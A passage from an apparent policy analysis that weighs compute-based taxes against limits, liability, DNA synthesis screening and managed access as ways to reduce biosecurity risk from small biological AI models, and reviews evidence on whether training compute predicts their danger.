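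Neither law adds up the compute of separate models. Under a tax exemption with the same limit, a company could train ten models with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each and avoid $900 million in tax. A rule based on total spending would prevent this. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

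Such rules protect the tax revenue collected from large companies but hardly affect low-compute models. A lab would have to train about 270,000 models the size of RoseTTAFold to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Aggregation could bring more derivatives under the tax. The tax office could count the parent model's compute when deciding whether a derivative is exempt, but tax only the new compute. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, anyone who fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model would lose the exemption, file a return and pay $420. Taxing the parent's compute as well would raise the bill to $6.3 million for $580 of work, and the government would tax that same compute again for every derivative.

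### Credits for university labs

RAISE exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI, and requires nothing in return. A tax could instead give academic developers a credit if they accept safeguards, such as leaving certain data out of training, checking who uses the model or keeping its weights on a secure server.

The credit has to offset a substantial charge. If a lab faced the $1 million fixed charge for using the most sensitive data, and the safeguards cut the expected harm from $1 million to $200,000, an $800,000 credit would match the reduction. The government might waive the remaining $200,000 charge for work with large public benefits.

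A company could also pay a university to train a model and then take over the model. The credit should therefore end if the model passes to anyone who hasn't accepted the same safeguards.

Somebody has to decide which safeguards are good enough. In *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues use a theoretical model to study regulators who can grant exemptions case by case. Where the underlying rule is inflexible, this discretion can make society better off and may even reduce pollution, but the result depends on a benevolent regulator with full information. A tax office would know much less about the labs' models than the labs do. It could leave less room for favouritism by publishing a list of safeguards with a fixed credit for each, but labs would then choose the ones that earn the most credit for the least cost.

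## The case that a tax is the wrong instrument

Once a government has published a list of acceptable safeguards, it could require them and drop the tax. Economists have long debated whether to tax a harm or restrict it, and several of their arguments for restriction apply especially strongly to small dangerous models, because catastrophes are rare and enormous and the developer is often too poor to pay for the damage.

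### A charge a thousand times the cost of training

If a small biological model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an event that does $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million, and a corrective tax would charge the developer that amount. Training a model like RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000. Few university labs could pay a tax a thousand times their computing bill, so the tax would effectively ban most of them from training such models.

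A ban may be the right outcome if the model is worth less than $10 million to everyone who would benefit from it. But this ban applies only to developers who can't afford the tax. A drug company that expected to earn $50 million from the same model would pay the tax and train it, even if its security was worse than the university's. A government that considers a model this dangerous presumably wants to know who has it and how they protect it, but it learns little about either from a tax payment. A tax that the government expects almost nobody to pay also raises legal questions.

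Like the release charge, this charge is extremely sensitive to the probability. At 1 in 10 million it falls to $100,000, which a well-funded lab might be able to pay, and at 1 in a billion it is $1,000, which would not stop any serious project. The tax office would more or less have to guess the probability, and its guess would determine whether the charge worked as a ban or a small fee.

### When a limit beats a price

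Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* showed that a limit is sometimes better than a tax when the government doesn't know what it costs firms to reduce a harm. Economists usually prefer a tax in that situation because firms that can reduce the harm cheaply will do so to save tax, and the others will pay it.

In Weitzman's model, a government wants firms to produce some quantity of a good thing, such as clean air. If it knew all the costs and benefits, it could name either the right price or the right quantity and get the same result. But it has to act before it knows the costs. If it fixes the quantity, it gets that quantity even when the cost turns out to be very high. If it fixes a price, firms produce less than it intended when costs are high and more when they are low. The advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately:

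Δ = σ²(B'' + C'') ÷ (2C''²)

- Δ is the expected gain in money from fixing the price instead of the quantity. If it is negative, fixing the quantity is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit.
- C'' is the amount by which marginal cost rises with each further unit. It is positive.
- B'' is the amount by which the benefit of one more unit changes with each further unit. It is negative, because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the one before.

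If each further unit of pollution does much more damage than the last, each further unit of clean air that firms fail to produce is a much bigger loss than the last, which makes B'' strongly negative. A limit then works better than a tax, because missing the government's target by a wide margin would do severe damage.

Take a company that trains many biological models, and count the ones it trains without a dangerous dataset as "clean". Keeping each further model clean costs the company $1 million more than the one before (C'' = 1), and the government's estimate of marginal cost is typically $2 million off (σ² = 4). If the benefit of each further clean model falls by $0.5 million, a price is better by $1 million. If the benefit falls by $3 million, a limit is better by $4 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

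The difference arises when the government misjudges costs. Suppose costs turn out $2 million higher than it expected. Under a price, the company keeps two fewer models clean. The company saves $2 million more than the value of two clean models at the government's price, while the public loses $1 million more than that value in the first case and $6 million more in the second.

Weitzman's extreme example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply the planes would be wasteful, since some airlines could supply them more cheaply than others, but it would still be better than offering a price without knowing how many planes that would bring.

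It is hard to say whether the harm from small models rises steeply with their number. Hospitals and vaccine makers can probably cope with one outbreak far better than with three at once, which would favour a limit over a price. But the first published model with a dangerous ability may do most of the damage, since anyone can copy it. Weitzman's formula doesn't cover that case, but a price looks even worse there, because cutting the number of such releases from ten to one would achieve almost nothing.

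Two other parts of Weitzman's analysis count against a tax here. A footnote discusses cases in which the most expensive precautions are also the ones that do the most good. That seems likely in biology, because the lab that would lose most by leaving out data on human viruses is probably the lab whose model would learn most from it. Faced with a tax, that lab would pay it and keep the data. Weitzman also notes that it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment, so a tax is at a disadvantage there. Similarly, an inspector can check whether a model's weights are public much more easily than anyone can measure how dangerous the model is.

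Low-compute models come from a great many developers, which counts in favour of a tax. When many firms have unrelated costs, high costs at some offset low costs at others, and a tax leads firms to take the cheapest precautions first. If ten companies shared the work in the second example and their combined cost curve stayed the same, the limit's $4 million advantage would become a $1.4 million advantage for the tax.

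The basic rule seems to hold even though dangerous models cross borders. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) found that when pollution spreads between countries whose uncertainties are unrelated, each country should still choose between a price and a quantity limit by comparing the same two slopes.

### A tax that rises with the harm

The strongest defence of taxes comes from Kaplow and Shavell (2002), who point out in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that Weitzman's case for limits assumes a tax with a single fixed rate. A government could instead publish a schedule in which the rate rises with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income.

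Suppose the first model a company trains on dangerous data does $1 million of expected harm, the second $2 million, the third $3 million and so on. If each model is worth $2.5 million to the company, it should train two. If each is worth $4.5 million, it should train four. A tax equal to each model's expected harm leads the company to train the right number in both cases, even though the tax office doesn't know what the models are worth. A limit of three would allow a third model in the first case, which does $3 million of harm for $2.5 million of value, and forbid a fourth in the second case, which is worth $4.5 million and does $4 million of harm.

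Kaplow and Shavell describe a limit as a tax that is zero up to some quantity and prohibitive beyond it. Such a schedule is unlikely to match the harm closely. They also reject the common belief that uncertainty about harm favours limits. A government that doesn't know the true harm should charge the expected harm, which still beats a limit because firms use what they know about their own costs. Weitzman had accepted that a full tax schedule could do better, but thought it too complicated to use.

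For this argument to hold for small AI models, the government would have to know several things.

A tax has to be levied on something the state can measure. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the state can observe the level of the harmful activity, such as tonnes of a pollutant. Training compute is also observable, but two small models trained with the same compute can differ enormously in danger, and they would owe the same tax under a rate that rises with FLOP.

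To set the tax, a government would also need to estimate the average harm at each level of whatever it measured, which means putting a probability on events that have never happened. A government that sets a limit has to guess too, but sometimes a rough guess is enough. Suppose that a model's expected harm is somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and that nobody would gain more than $200,000 from it. The government can ban the model without knowing where in that range the harm lies. Any tax above $200,000 would have the same effect. A tax does better than a ban only if some developers would gain more than the harm they cause, and the government needs a fairly accurate estimate of that harm to let only those developers proceed.

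When many firms contribute to one harm, the damage each does depends on what the others are doing. Kaplow and Shavell concede that their simple schedule can't produce the ideal result in that case, and say their discussion of it relies partly on informal judgments. They expect the government to adjust the rate from one period to the next until it is about right. That is reasonable for a factory that emits sulphur dioxide every week, but with open weights the adjustment may come too late, because nobody can take back a model once it is released.

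Finally, the basic schedule assumes that the cost of precautions is unrelated to the harm they prevent. Kaplow and Shavell think this is usually true of pollution, since how a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the technology for filtering it. The assumption is much more doubtful for viral data, which is useful and dangerous for much the same reasons. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a tax could still be the better instrument if it were adjusted for the connection between cost and harm, but the government would then also have to estimate that connection.

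### The developers who pay and the people who don't

Since people planning an attack won't report their models, a tax can reduce misuse only through honest developers whose models others might later misuse.

Those developers can take useful precautions, such as checking who uses a model. But a tax on the amount of an activity gives nobody a reason to carry it out more carefully, as Shavell (2010) explains in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*. In the paper's example, a tax on each tonne of oil shipped leads companies to ship less, but it doesn't lead them to train their crews better or install sonar. In Shavell's economic model, taxed companies take no precautions.

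The tax office could give a discount for each precaution, but it would then have to verify them, including those the developer takes after paying the tax. For example, a lab could check its users carefully for a year and then stop.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biological model produces information, which an attacker would still have to turn into physical material. Synthesis screening acts at that step. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that the customer is legitimate. The cost falls on a fairly small industry, and screening applies regardless of how much compute anyone used.

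In the United States, screening has been tied to research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that the White House issued a framework in April 2024 as a condition of federal funding for the life sciences, and that a May 2025 executive order told agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives the main points:

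- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
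- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded labs, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration can also rewrite it.

Biosecurity experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States and leaves open other routes to a dangerous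 pathogen. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness.

Congress could extend screening to every buyer. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a proposal from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory for all providers selling to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

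In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, a general law that would make screening mandatory, but a proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses the EU's efforts alongside those of the United Kingdom and New Zealand, and suggests that strict rules for access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty.

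Wide screening coverage is still a goal. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030 that more than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, some providers would not screen, and an attacker needs only one. The targets therefore include keeping outsiders uncertain about which providers might let an order through. Screening tools also have to recognise AI-designed sequences that may not resemble any listed sequence. Screening does not prevent cyberattacks, which need no physical material.

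### Managed access to biological models

Managed access limits who can use a dangerous model. The developer keeps the model on a server, and users have to show who they are and why they need it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a 2026 paper by Carter for NTI based partly on interviews with more than 20 experts, proposes stricter checks for riskier tools. It also recommends that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the procedures, which would lower those developers' costs, whereas a tax would raise them.

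Managed access also protects other safeguards, because users who can't download a model can't remove its restrictions. The host can also cut off a user who behaves suspiciously. Some frontier developers already restrict access in a similar way. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and other research biology abilities from general use in its most capable model.

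The same article describes an August 2026 roadmap from the research organisation RAND, with nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. They would restrict dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers. Public health preparedness is one of the deterrents, because an attack is less attractive if a country can contain it. None of the measures that Axios describes is a tax. Steph Guerra, the lead author, worries more about open tools and data from universities than about drug companies, which already keep theirs private. She would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive datasets, much as the Biosecurity Data Levels would. She also says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

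Managed access fails when a model is already public or another lab publishes an equivalent one. A dangerous model that costs $10,000 to train is fairly easy to reproduce for anyone with the data and skill. A voluntary scheme also leaves out the developers who care least about the danger. A law could bind them, but only in the countries that passed it. Strict checks would also slow down honest scientists, particularly those at small or little-known institutions, which is why Carter treats fair access as a principle equal to security.

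### Liability and insurance

Under liability, a court makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards, so the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, and the administrative cost. Developers know their models better than officials do, and courts act only after harm occurs, so knowledge and administrative cost both favour liability. But developers may be unable to pay for the harm or may never be sued, and both possibilities count heavily against liability.

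Economists call someone who can't pay a court's award "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything they have. If a lab with $5 million in assets ran a 1 in 100,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm, its expected payment would be $50, so it would have no financial reason to spend even $100 on preventing that harm.

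Shavell considers several remedies. The law could extend liability to someone richer who has some control over the lab, such as its university, or require the lab to carry insurance. The table applies both remedies to the same model, assuming that a lawsuit always follows and succeeds.

| Who pays after the disaster | Most they can pay | Expected payment | Share of the $10 million expected harm |
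|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $5 million | $50 | 0.0005% |
| Insurer, under a $1 billion policy | $1 billion | $10,000 | 0.1% |
| University | $5 billion | $50,000 | 0.5% |

Compulsory insurance is attractive because labs pay the premium before any harm occurs. If a policy covered the full loss, the premium would equal the expected harm and work like a tax, set by an insurer with a strong interest in estimating that harm accurately. Shavell finds that this leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because a fully insured lab loses nothing in an accident and pays no less for being careful. An insurer could probably check that a model is stored on a secure server, but it would have more trouble checking that no employee shares the file.

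But no ordinary insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, so the insurer would be judgment proof as well. The government could instead require developers to hold enough assets, but this would exclude those who could pay for the expected harm and not the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant with an expected loss of $100,000 and a possible loss of several million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that both asset requirements and compulsory insurance can keep out people who should be allowed to take part. If the possible loss is $1 trillion, an asset requirement would exclude almost everyone.

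Lawsuits are also unlikely, because after a pandemic investigators might never find the attacker, let alone the model that helped. Shavell's comparison of taxes and liability suggests that taxes suit widespread pollution, where each tonne does about the same harm and its source is hard to prove. Liability works better for accidents such as oil spills, where the danger varies widely between companies and the culprit is usually obvious. Small AI models vary widely in danger and the culprit is hard to identify, so neither instrument fits well.

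Liability is more useful for smaller harms. Suppose a cyber model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage, and its developer has $5 million. If victims can trace the attack to the model, the developer can expect to pay $5,000, a quarter of the $20,000 expected harm. That is far too little, but it still justifies some testing.

### What a tax could still add

Inability to pay is much less of a problem for a tax collected in advance, as Shavell notes, because the tax equals the expected harm instead of the actual harm. The developer of that cyber model can't pay $20 million after an attack, but can easily pay $20,000 before one. Shavell finds that the best combination makes those who lose in court pay for all the harm, and uses the tax to cover what lawsuits miss. Shavell's formula deals with harm that escapes a lawsuit, but the same reasoning roughly applies to harm that a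 developer can't pay for:

tax = expected harm × (1 − share that liability covers)

For the cyber model, liability covers a quarter of the expected harm, so the tax would be $15,000. For the biological model, liability covers almost none of it, so the tax would again be $10 million.

A tax could also supplement direct rules. A lab that follows every rule still creates some risk, and Shavell observes that regulation doesn't make the lab pay for it, so too many people may take up the activity. Suppose screening and managed access together cut each model's chance of causing a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, leaving $100,000 of expected harm per model, or $100 million for a thousand models. A charge of $100,000 would make developers consider whether each model was worth its expected harm. But if the true chance were 1 in a billion, the right charge would be $1,000, less than the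 $2,000 of paperwork assumed earlier for a small taxpayer. The government would therefore need to know how well its other policies worked to judge whether the charge was worth collecting.

Any such charge would have to depend on what the model can do and how its developer protects it, and a plain compute tax depends on neither. For models as small as RoseTTAFold, the tax would add practically nothing to screening and managed access except revenue, which could help pay for defences.

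For frontier models, a tax compares much more favorably with liability. A company that spends more than $1 billion on a training run could probably raise another $1 billion for the tax, but it could not pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people. A lawsuit could cost the company no more than it owns, while a tax paid in advance could also charge it for harm beyond that amount.

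## Does training compute predict danger in biological models?

The responses to the gap are based on different guesses about whether biological models become more dangerous roughly in step with their training compute. Nobody has tested this directly on a large set of models, but several groups have gathered some relevant evidence.

### How much compute biological models use

In 2026 Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models for biology, nearly all released since September 2024. Its staff searched academic databases, used language models to filter about 34,000 candidate papers, and had another language model extract the details. Researchers checked 72 notable models by hand.

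The training compute in these papers ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. At the illustrative rate of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, the tax would range from ten cents to $1 million. Figures exist for only a small share of the models, because most papers don't report compute and Epoch told the language model not to estimate it. The database also omits some papers behind paywalls and probably most of the models that drug companies keep private.

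Developers made 253 of the models by fine-tuning an existing one, most often one from the ESM-2 family of protein models. Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were frontier language models. Excluding frontier language models, the share was 1.4%. Epoch did not check whether the safeguards worked.

Epoch thinks that data limits progress in biology more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. This is an expert judgement that Epoch didn't calculate from the database. It is also one of Epoch's reasons for putting less effort into compute estimates, which makes it hard to check the judgement against the database.

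A separate analysis by Epoch AI suggests that compute does matter to developers. The compute used to train the top protein language models has grown about 3.7 times a year since 2021, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 6.0. For specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, it has recently grown 2.2 times a year. Both rates are well below the eight- to tenfold growth that Epoch reported earlier for biological models. The estimates rest on only 18 language models and 17 specialised ones, and they depend on how many top models are counted. Counting the top ten at any time instead of the top four lowers the growth rate for protein language models to 2.7 times a year, with an uncertainty range that includes a decline.

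Training compute predicts performance better across versions of one biological model than across different kinds of model. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025) reports that the protein model ESM3's predictions improved with training FLOP across versions of 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. But NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still beat large general biological models on specific tasks, such as predicting how active a gene will be. Even within one model family, the benefits of scale can be uneven. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) reports that scale improves the handling of some viral families more than others.

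### The tools that experts rate as dangerous

The Global Risk Index is the closest thing to a measure of danger. RAND Europe built it with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Global Risk Index*, a talk on the project, Zakaria (2026) explains that the team collected 1,131 biological tools from papers, expert suggestions and targeted searches. It cut these to 367 that might have frontier capabilities, and then to 57 that covered a range of tasks and designs. It scored each of the 57 on abilities relevant to misuse and on maturity and availability, and combined the scores into a rating.

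RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

Training compute was not one of the criteria. Zakaria says that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute, so the raters don't think low compute makes a tool safe. But the published results don't show whether the Red tools used more compute than the others, which anyone setting a tax rate would want to know.

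The ratings are also only weak evidence of how common dangerous tools are. Thirteen of the 57 scored tools (23%) were rated Red, but the team picked those 57 because they looked advanced. The share across all 1,131 tools would be 1.1% if none of the others deserved a Red rating, but it could be higher because nobody scored them.

The score also counts availability, so a tool can rate higher because it is easier to get. More than 60% of the tools in the top group are open source. Counting availability makes sense for a government deciding where to look first, but it makes the score harder to use for comparing compute with ability.

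### Withholding viral data

Better evidence comes from developers who left certain data out of training. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says the company removed virus data from the training set of its open ESM3 model, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. The Arc Institute left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes when it trained Evo 2.

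Both models did worse on viruses after their developers left virus data out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this noticeably reduced ESM3's scores on virus benchmarks, and that Evo 2 was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would survive and reproduce. According to ScienceBlog, Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tasks involving viruses of eukaryotes. Leaving out the data barely changed how much compute the developers used, so a training-compute tax would have been almost the same.

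The Evo 2 result is weaker than it looks, because nobody trained an otherwise identical model on the full data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison on a smaller scale, using protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on data with and without viral proteins. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so compute rose in proportion to size. By the rule of thumb, the largest used 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, 375 times as much as the smallest.

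One test has a model rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compares its ranking with one based on laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how scores on viral proteins changed with model size.

| Training data | 8 million parameters (tax: $15) | 3 billion parameters (tax: $5,670) |
|---|---|---|
| With viral proteins | Starting point | +0.196 |
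| Without viral proteins | About the same | +0.071 |

The viral data made practically no difference at the smallest size but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement at the largest. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by almost exactly the same amount with and without the viral data.

Compute and data both matter, and each makes the other more useful. The smallest model gained nothing from the data, which suggests that data isn't the only thing that counts. Two models that would owe the same tax differ by 0.124 on the task that matters, which is hard to reconcile with compute being a good proxy for danger.

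Most of the average loss in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza. A higher tax rate on all viral data would therefore apply to some data that hardly affected the model's performance on this test. Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance at modest cost.

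The National Academies think it is not feasible to identify in advance which data points lead to risky predictions while keeping those that lead to useful ones. To remove the risky data, developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which the National Academies consider impractical because the models' abilities depend on it. A tax on data would need equally broad categories, though it would be less restrictive than exclusion because developers could pay and still use the data.

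### What the data cost

AlphaFold 2 cost far less to train than its data cost to produce. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training it cost about $1 million at 2021 cloud prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures it relied on, cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. That is about 12,000 times the original training cost, and up to 240,000 times the cost on 2026 hardware.

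*RCSB Protein Data Bank*, written by the archive's staff, puts the cost of replacing the archive at more than $13 billion. *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* gives a range of $1 billion to $10 billion for an earlier version with nearly 90,000 structures, at around $70,000 each. The lowest estimate, $1 billion, is a thousand times the 2021 training cost.

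But the cost of data is no longer much of an obstacle to predicting protein structures. AlphaFold's developers didn't pay for the archive, and neither does anyone who downloads it now. Data that was expensive to produce holds back only people who can't get it. According to Righetti and colleagues, three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

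Dangerous abilities may be different, because some may need measurements that nobody has made or published. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, but they are uncertain and expect the answer to vary by problem. They quote the researcher John Halstead, who warned in 2024 that some models trained with little compute and little data might still help a great deal with a narrow harmful task. A tax on compute or on the amount of data would not cover such a model.

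Some of the most valuable data is also becoming harder for outsiders to see. NTI describes drug companies training models on their own private data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that outsiders can't easily judge the ability of models trained on private or state-controlled data. A tax office that set rates by data type would have the same difficulty.

### From a design to a working pathogen

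All of this assumes that biological models are dangerous enough to tax. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and found no immediate risk. They knew of no case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause harm. Much of the research was speculative, and few studies covered more than what a model could do on a computer.

Peppin and colleagues mainly argue that a design is only one step. An attacker also has to make the organism, test it and release it, which takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials. The designs are also less reliable than they may seem. Drug researchers found AlphaFold's predicted structures less useful than experimental ones for some tasks, partly because the model relies on learned patterns and includes very little physics or chemistry. Peppin and colleagues expected progress to be slow and uneven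 because biological data is expensive and often private.

The expected harm from a tool depends heavily on the later steps, which require laboratories and supplies, and a tax office can't assess those from the tool's training compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a usable design and a 1% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. A tool that raises the first number to 50% raises the overall chance to 0.5%. If the chance of completing everything else were one in a million, the same tool would add very little risk in absolute terms.

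Peppin and colleagues don't dismiss future risk, and they want researchers to pay more attention to specialised biological models. They also criticise compute thresholds for biological tools, partly because small models sometimes match or beat larger ones. People can agree that compute is a poor way to identify dangerous models even if they disagree about how great the danger is.

According to *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), the National Academies similarly concluded in 2025 that the AI tools of the time could not design and build a new transmissible agent, because the data and scientific understanding were lacking. They also noted that there was little empirical research on the risks of these tools, so their conclusion rested on fairly thin evidence.

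Researchers have since used genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. ScienceBlog puts the success rate at about 5.6%, which implies that the researchers tested around 285 designs. These viruses don't infect people, and someone still had to build and test every design in a laboratory. But the result weakens the earlier reassurance, because an AI model designed whole viruses that could reproduce.

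Trials with novices have had mixed results. NTI describes one randomised trial in which access to language models did not significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work. In another, the group with a model finished more of its laboratory tasks, but there were too few participants to be sure that the model was the reason. A third study found that models helped substantially with biology tasks done on a computer. The first trial reflects the models of mid-2025, and today's are much stronger, so its result offers little reassurance about current models.

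Test scores can mislead in either direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy in computer tests may not predict performance in a laboratory, and that a model can pass some sequence tests by picking up simple statistical features, such as sequence length, without learning any useful biology. The ranking test in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment is better than most in this respect because it uses laboratory measurements, but the ability to predict a mutation's effect falls far short of the ability to make a virus.

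### Agents that operate biological tools

Language-model agents may be lowering one of the barriers that Peppin and colleagues relied on, lack of expertise. An agent is a language model that can browse, run code and carry out a task in several steps. The RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven agents.

The first part tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. When the question described a function, such as designing a protein, many agents scored at or near 80%. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario and they had to work out which function they needed.

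In the second part, the agents tried simple tasks with two tools, ESM3 and one that predicts which changes help a virus evade the immune system. They could operate both, but most did not succeed every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, which suggests that an expert user would also struggle to know what to tell an agent.

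Closed models often refused tasks, particularly those involving viral proteins. These refusals lower the risk from those models but make it harder to learn what the models could do if they didn't refuse.

Lee and colleagues describe their tasks as an early stage of interaction, and no agent designed anything dangerous. Still, the tests suggest that agents could help people without much training use these tools, and developers have released stronger models since. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development.

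AI agents can make an old tool more dangerous without anyone retraining it, so the tool's developer would owe no further tax. Zakaria thinks the risk changes fundamentally once a tool is connected to a general model that can plan. The Belfer Center likewise attributes the risk to the combination of frontier models, biological datasets and manufacturing.

This gives some support to taxing the frontier and accepting the gap. But Lee and colleagues tested open-weight models as well as closed ones, and they did not study how success varied with training compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, says that biological tools don't all carry the same risk. It concentrates on tools that contribute materially to design, engineering or experimental planning, and mostly excludes those used for harmless classification or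 quality control. That distinction depends on what a tool does, not on its training compute.

### The study that would settle the question

Researchers could test compute against data with a regression that includes both. They would need a large sample of biological models, a rating of what each could contribute to misuse, its training compute and the type of data it trained on. The equation could be:

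capability = a + b × log(compute) + c × data + d × data × log(compute)

"Data" is 1 if the model trained on sensitive data, such as that in the upper Biosecurity Data Levels, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm is to base 10, so ten times more compute raises capability by b without sensitive data and by b + d with it. The part of sensitive data's effect that does not depend on compute is c.

The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues gives a rough idea of the answer, with viral proteins as the sensitive data. If scores rose in a straight line between the smallest and largest models, ten times more compute added about 0.028 to the score without viral data (b) and 0.076 with it (b + d). Measured from the smallest model, c was about zero.

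Across the four models in the table, training compute explains about 70% of the variation in scores (an R² of about 0.7). That is a fairly good result for a compute tax, because under some conditions R² equals the share of the possible benefit that a tax on a proxy achieves. But the result depends on comparing models whose compute spans a 375-fold range. Compute explains none of the difference between the two largest models, which used the same amount. The scores also measure accuracy rather than harm, and nobody knows how quickly harm rises with accuracy.

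A regression on real tools would have to cope with several problems that the experiment avoided:

- Experts who know that a model trained on viral data may rate it as dangerous for that reason alone. The raters should therefore judge what the model can do without seeing its compute or data.
- Availability should stay out of the rating, because it affects who can use a model and not what the model can do.
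- A fine-tuned model needs a figure that includes its parent's compute. Otherwise many capable models will appear to have used almost none.
- Well-funded teams tend to have both more compute and better data, which makes it hard to separate the two. The sample would need some large models without sensitive data and some small ones with it.

The Global Risk Index is the obvious data source for testing whether training compute predicts danger. But Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed, so outsiders can't match its ratings to compute figures. RAND could itself regress the ratings on training compute and publish only the coefficients, without revealing the tools' names to people looking for dangerous ones.

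Even then, 57 tools are too few. Epoch had compute estimates for 163 of the 361 models in its earlier dataset, or 45%. At that rate, about 26 of RAND's 57 tools would have estimates, perhaps six of them rated Red. Rating all 1,131 tools would give a usable sample of around 500 but take a lot of expert time, although RAND is building an observatory that will partly automate the first screening of new tools.

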